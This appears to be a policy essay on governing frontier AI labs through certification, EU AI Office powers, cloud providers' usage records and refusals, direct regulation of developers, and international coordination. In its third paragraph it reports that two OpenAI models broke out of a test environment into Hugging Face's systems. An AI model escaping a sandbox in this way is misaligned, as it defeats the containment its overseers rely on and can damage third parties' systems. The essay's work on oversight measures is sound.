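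The industry could gain control over the certificate by helping to write the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, the center would develop its methods with the labs it will measure. The institute warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". It also argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government staff could assess them faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. That seems right, though many of those staff would have to come from the labs, and the government would need rules to keep them from assessing their former employers.

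The European Union has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal questions to model developers on August 24. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

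The office can also be slow to learn of problems. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026). The office now has a channel for any person or company to report a suspected violation. A cloud company could use it within the limits of its contracts and privacy law.

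### Starting with records

A government that cannot yet certify labs could start by having cloud providers keep records and report large projects. The regulator would decide what to investigate, and a provider would cut off a customer only when the regulator or a court ordered it to. This is the least demanding arrangement for providers, and it does not depend on a reliable safety test. But a dangerous project would continue until somebody read the report and acted.

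American officials would need a new law even for this. Heim and colleagues explain that the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about an industry but does not clearly allow continuous reporting and verification. Emergency economic powers cover only foreign customers. They also suggest that providers might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect customers' privacy, but it would require providers to make the judgments that this arrangement is meant to avoid.

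### Regulating the labs directly

An alternative to all five arrangements is to leave compute providers out and regulate the labs themselves. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

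Compute thresholds can miss capable models. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, for example, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed bill. Officials would also have to decide whether to count a failed run that engineers restart, and whether to cover small models trained with an efficient method that a large model produced.

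A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would give labs a reason not to look for them. A company's spending is easier to observe and changes less abruptly.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that no training meter would detect. A lab might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a skilled AI agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from public disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants, but they do not choose among them.

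Evaluators working inside labs would make such duties easier to verify. Anthropic's June framework would require each lab to engage at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and would require the evaluator to publish a review of the lab's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a rating and assignment system would keep labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The employee-like access that Amodei later proposed would let evaluators question staff and examine unfinished models, which a cloud company cannot do.

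Direct regulation is the better way to judge whether a known lab is safe. It puts the duty on the company that controls the model, and it works the same way for Google and Meta, which own their chips, as for labs that rent them.

### What compute providers would add

An evaluator inside a lab may still see only what the lab chooses to show. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by confirming how much money a client has with the client's bank, which they have to contact directly. The Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said a document showing an account with €3.95 billion was false. An AI evaluator could likewise ask each cloud company how many chip-hours the lab used, and compare the total with the training runs and other work the lab declared. A large difference would be a reason to look for an undeclared project.

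Providers could also identify developers that a spending threshold misses. At Tarn's price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so a company could buy the compute for seven such runs for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller ones, and say they have no very good answer. The regulator would at least learn from providers' reports which smaller developers were doing unusually large runs. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, although existing legal tests for common ownership should catch most that do.

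The power to refuse would be more useful against a developer that hid its owners or ignored an agency's orders while operating abroad than against the five known labs. An agency can order those labs to stop and go to court if they disobey.

If a lab owns its data centers, the second check has to come from somewhere else. Heim and colleagues propose licensing compute providers, including those that serve only their own company, and making a license or access to new chips depend on honest reporting. They also suggest whistleblower programs and rules to keep computing divisions independent enough of the labs they supply. Belfield would have auditors compare data centers' usage reports with inspections of the chips. These measures would cost more than getting billing records from Amazon, but without them Google and Meta would face a weaker check than labs that rent their computing power.

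### When one country requires refusal and another does not

Suppose the United States forbids providers from supplying uncertified labs and Japan does not. If the American law applies only on American soil, an uncertified lab could still rent from Amazon's data centers in Tokyo. If it applies to American companies wherever they operate, it would cover all five hyperscalers, and the lab would have to find enough chips among the remaining owners.

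Heim and colleagues warn that some governments might even invite customers to move, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Customers can easily use a distant data center over the internet, but long contracts with American cloud companies would keep the largest labs from leaving quickly. Smaller developers could move sooner, and foreign cloud companies would gradually gain business and put more compute beyond American law.

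If the European Union required cloud providers to refuse service to labs that break safety requirements and the United States did not, an American lab could train in Iowa without using a European data center. Europe would have more influence through its existing power to keep a model off its market, but the lab could still use the model internally or sell it elsewhere.

China could also choose not to make its cloud providers refuse service to labs that break safety rules, and Chinese labs could then train on Chinese chips regardless of what American providers did. American labs would argue that the rule put them at a disadvantage. They could make the same argument against direct regulation, so it concerns how strict the rules should be rather than whether cloud companies should help enforce them.

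Governments could use chip export controls to press other countries to adopt similar rules. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to certified countries. This may be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear technology, because many steps in the chip supply chain each have only one to three companies worldwide, while sensitive nuclear goods each have between six and 59 manufacturers. But the threat of being denied chips applies only to future chips. Heim and colleagues add that such a policy could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead.

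As a milder approach, allied governments could share some of the reports they collect, while an international body like FATF compares their rules. Heim and colleagues note that most governments want to stop organized crime and terrorist financing, but governments that doubt the dangers of AI may see loose rules as a way to attract investment.

Countries could also accept one another's certificates, so that an American provider would serve a lab that a trusted European regulator had approved. Aviation regulators already do this for aircraft, but they can still ground a plane that another country has certified. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, after its second crash in March 2019. A country that recognized foreign AI certificates should keep the same right to act on its own evidence.
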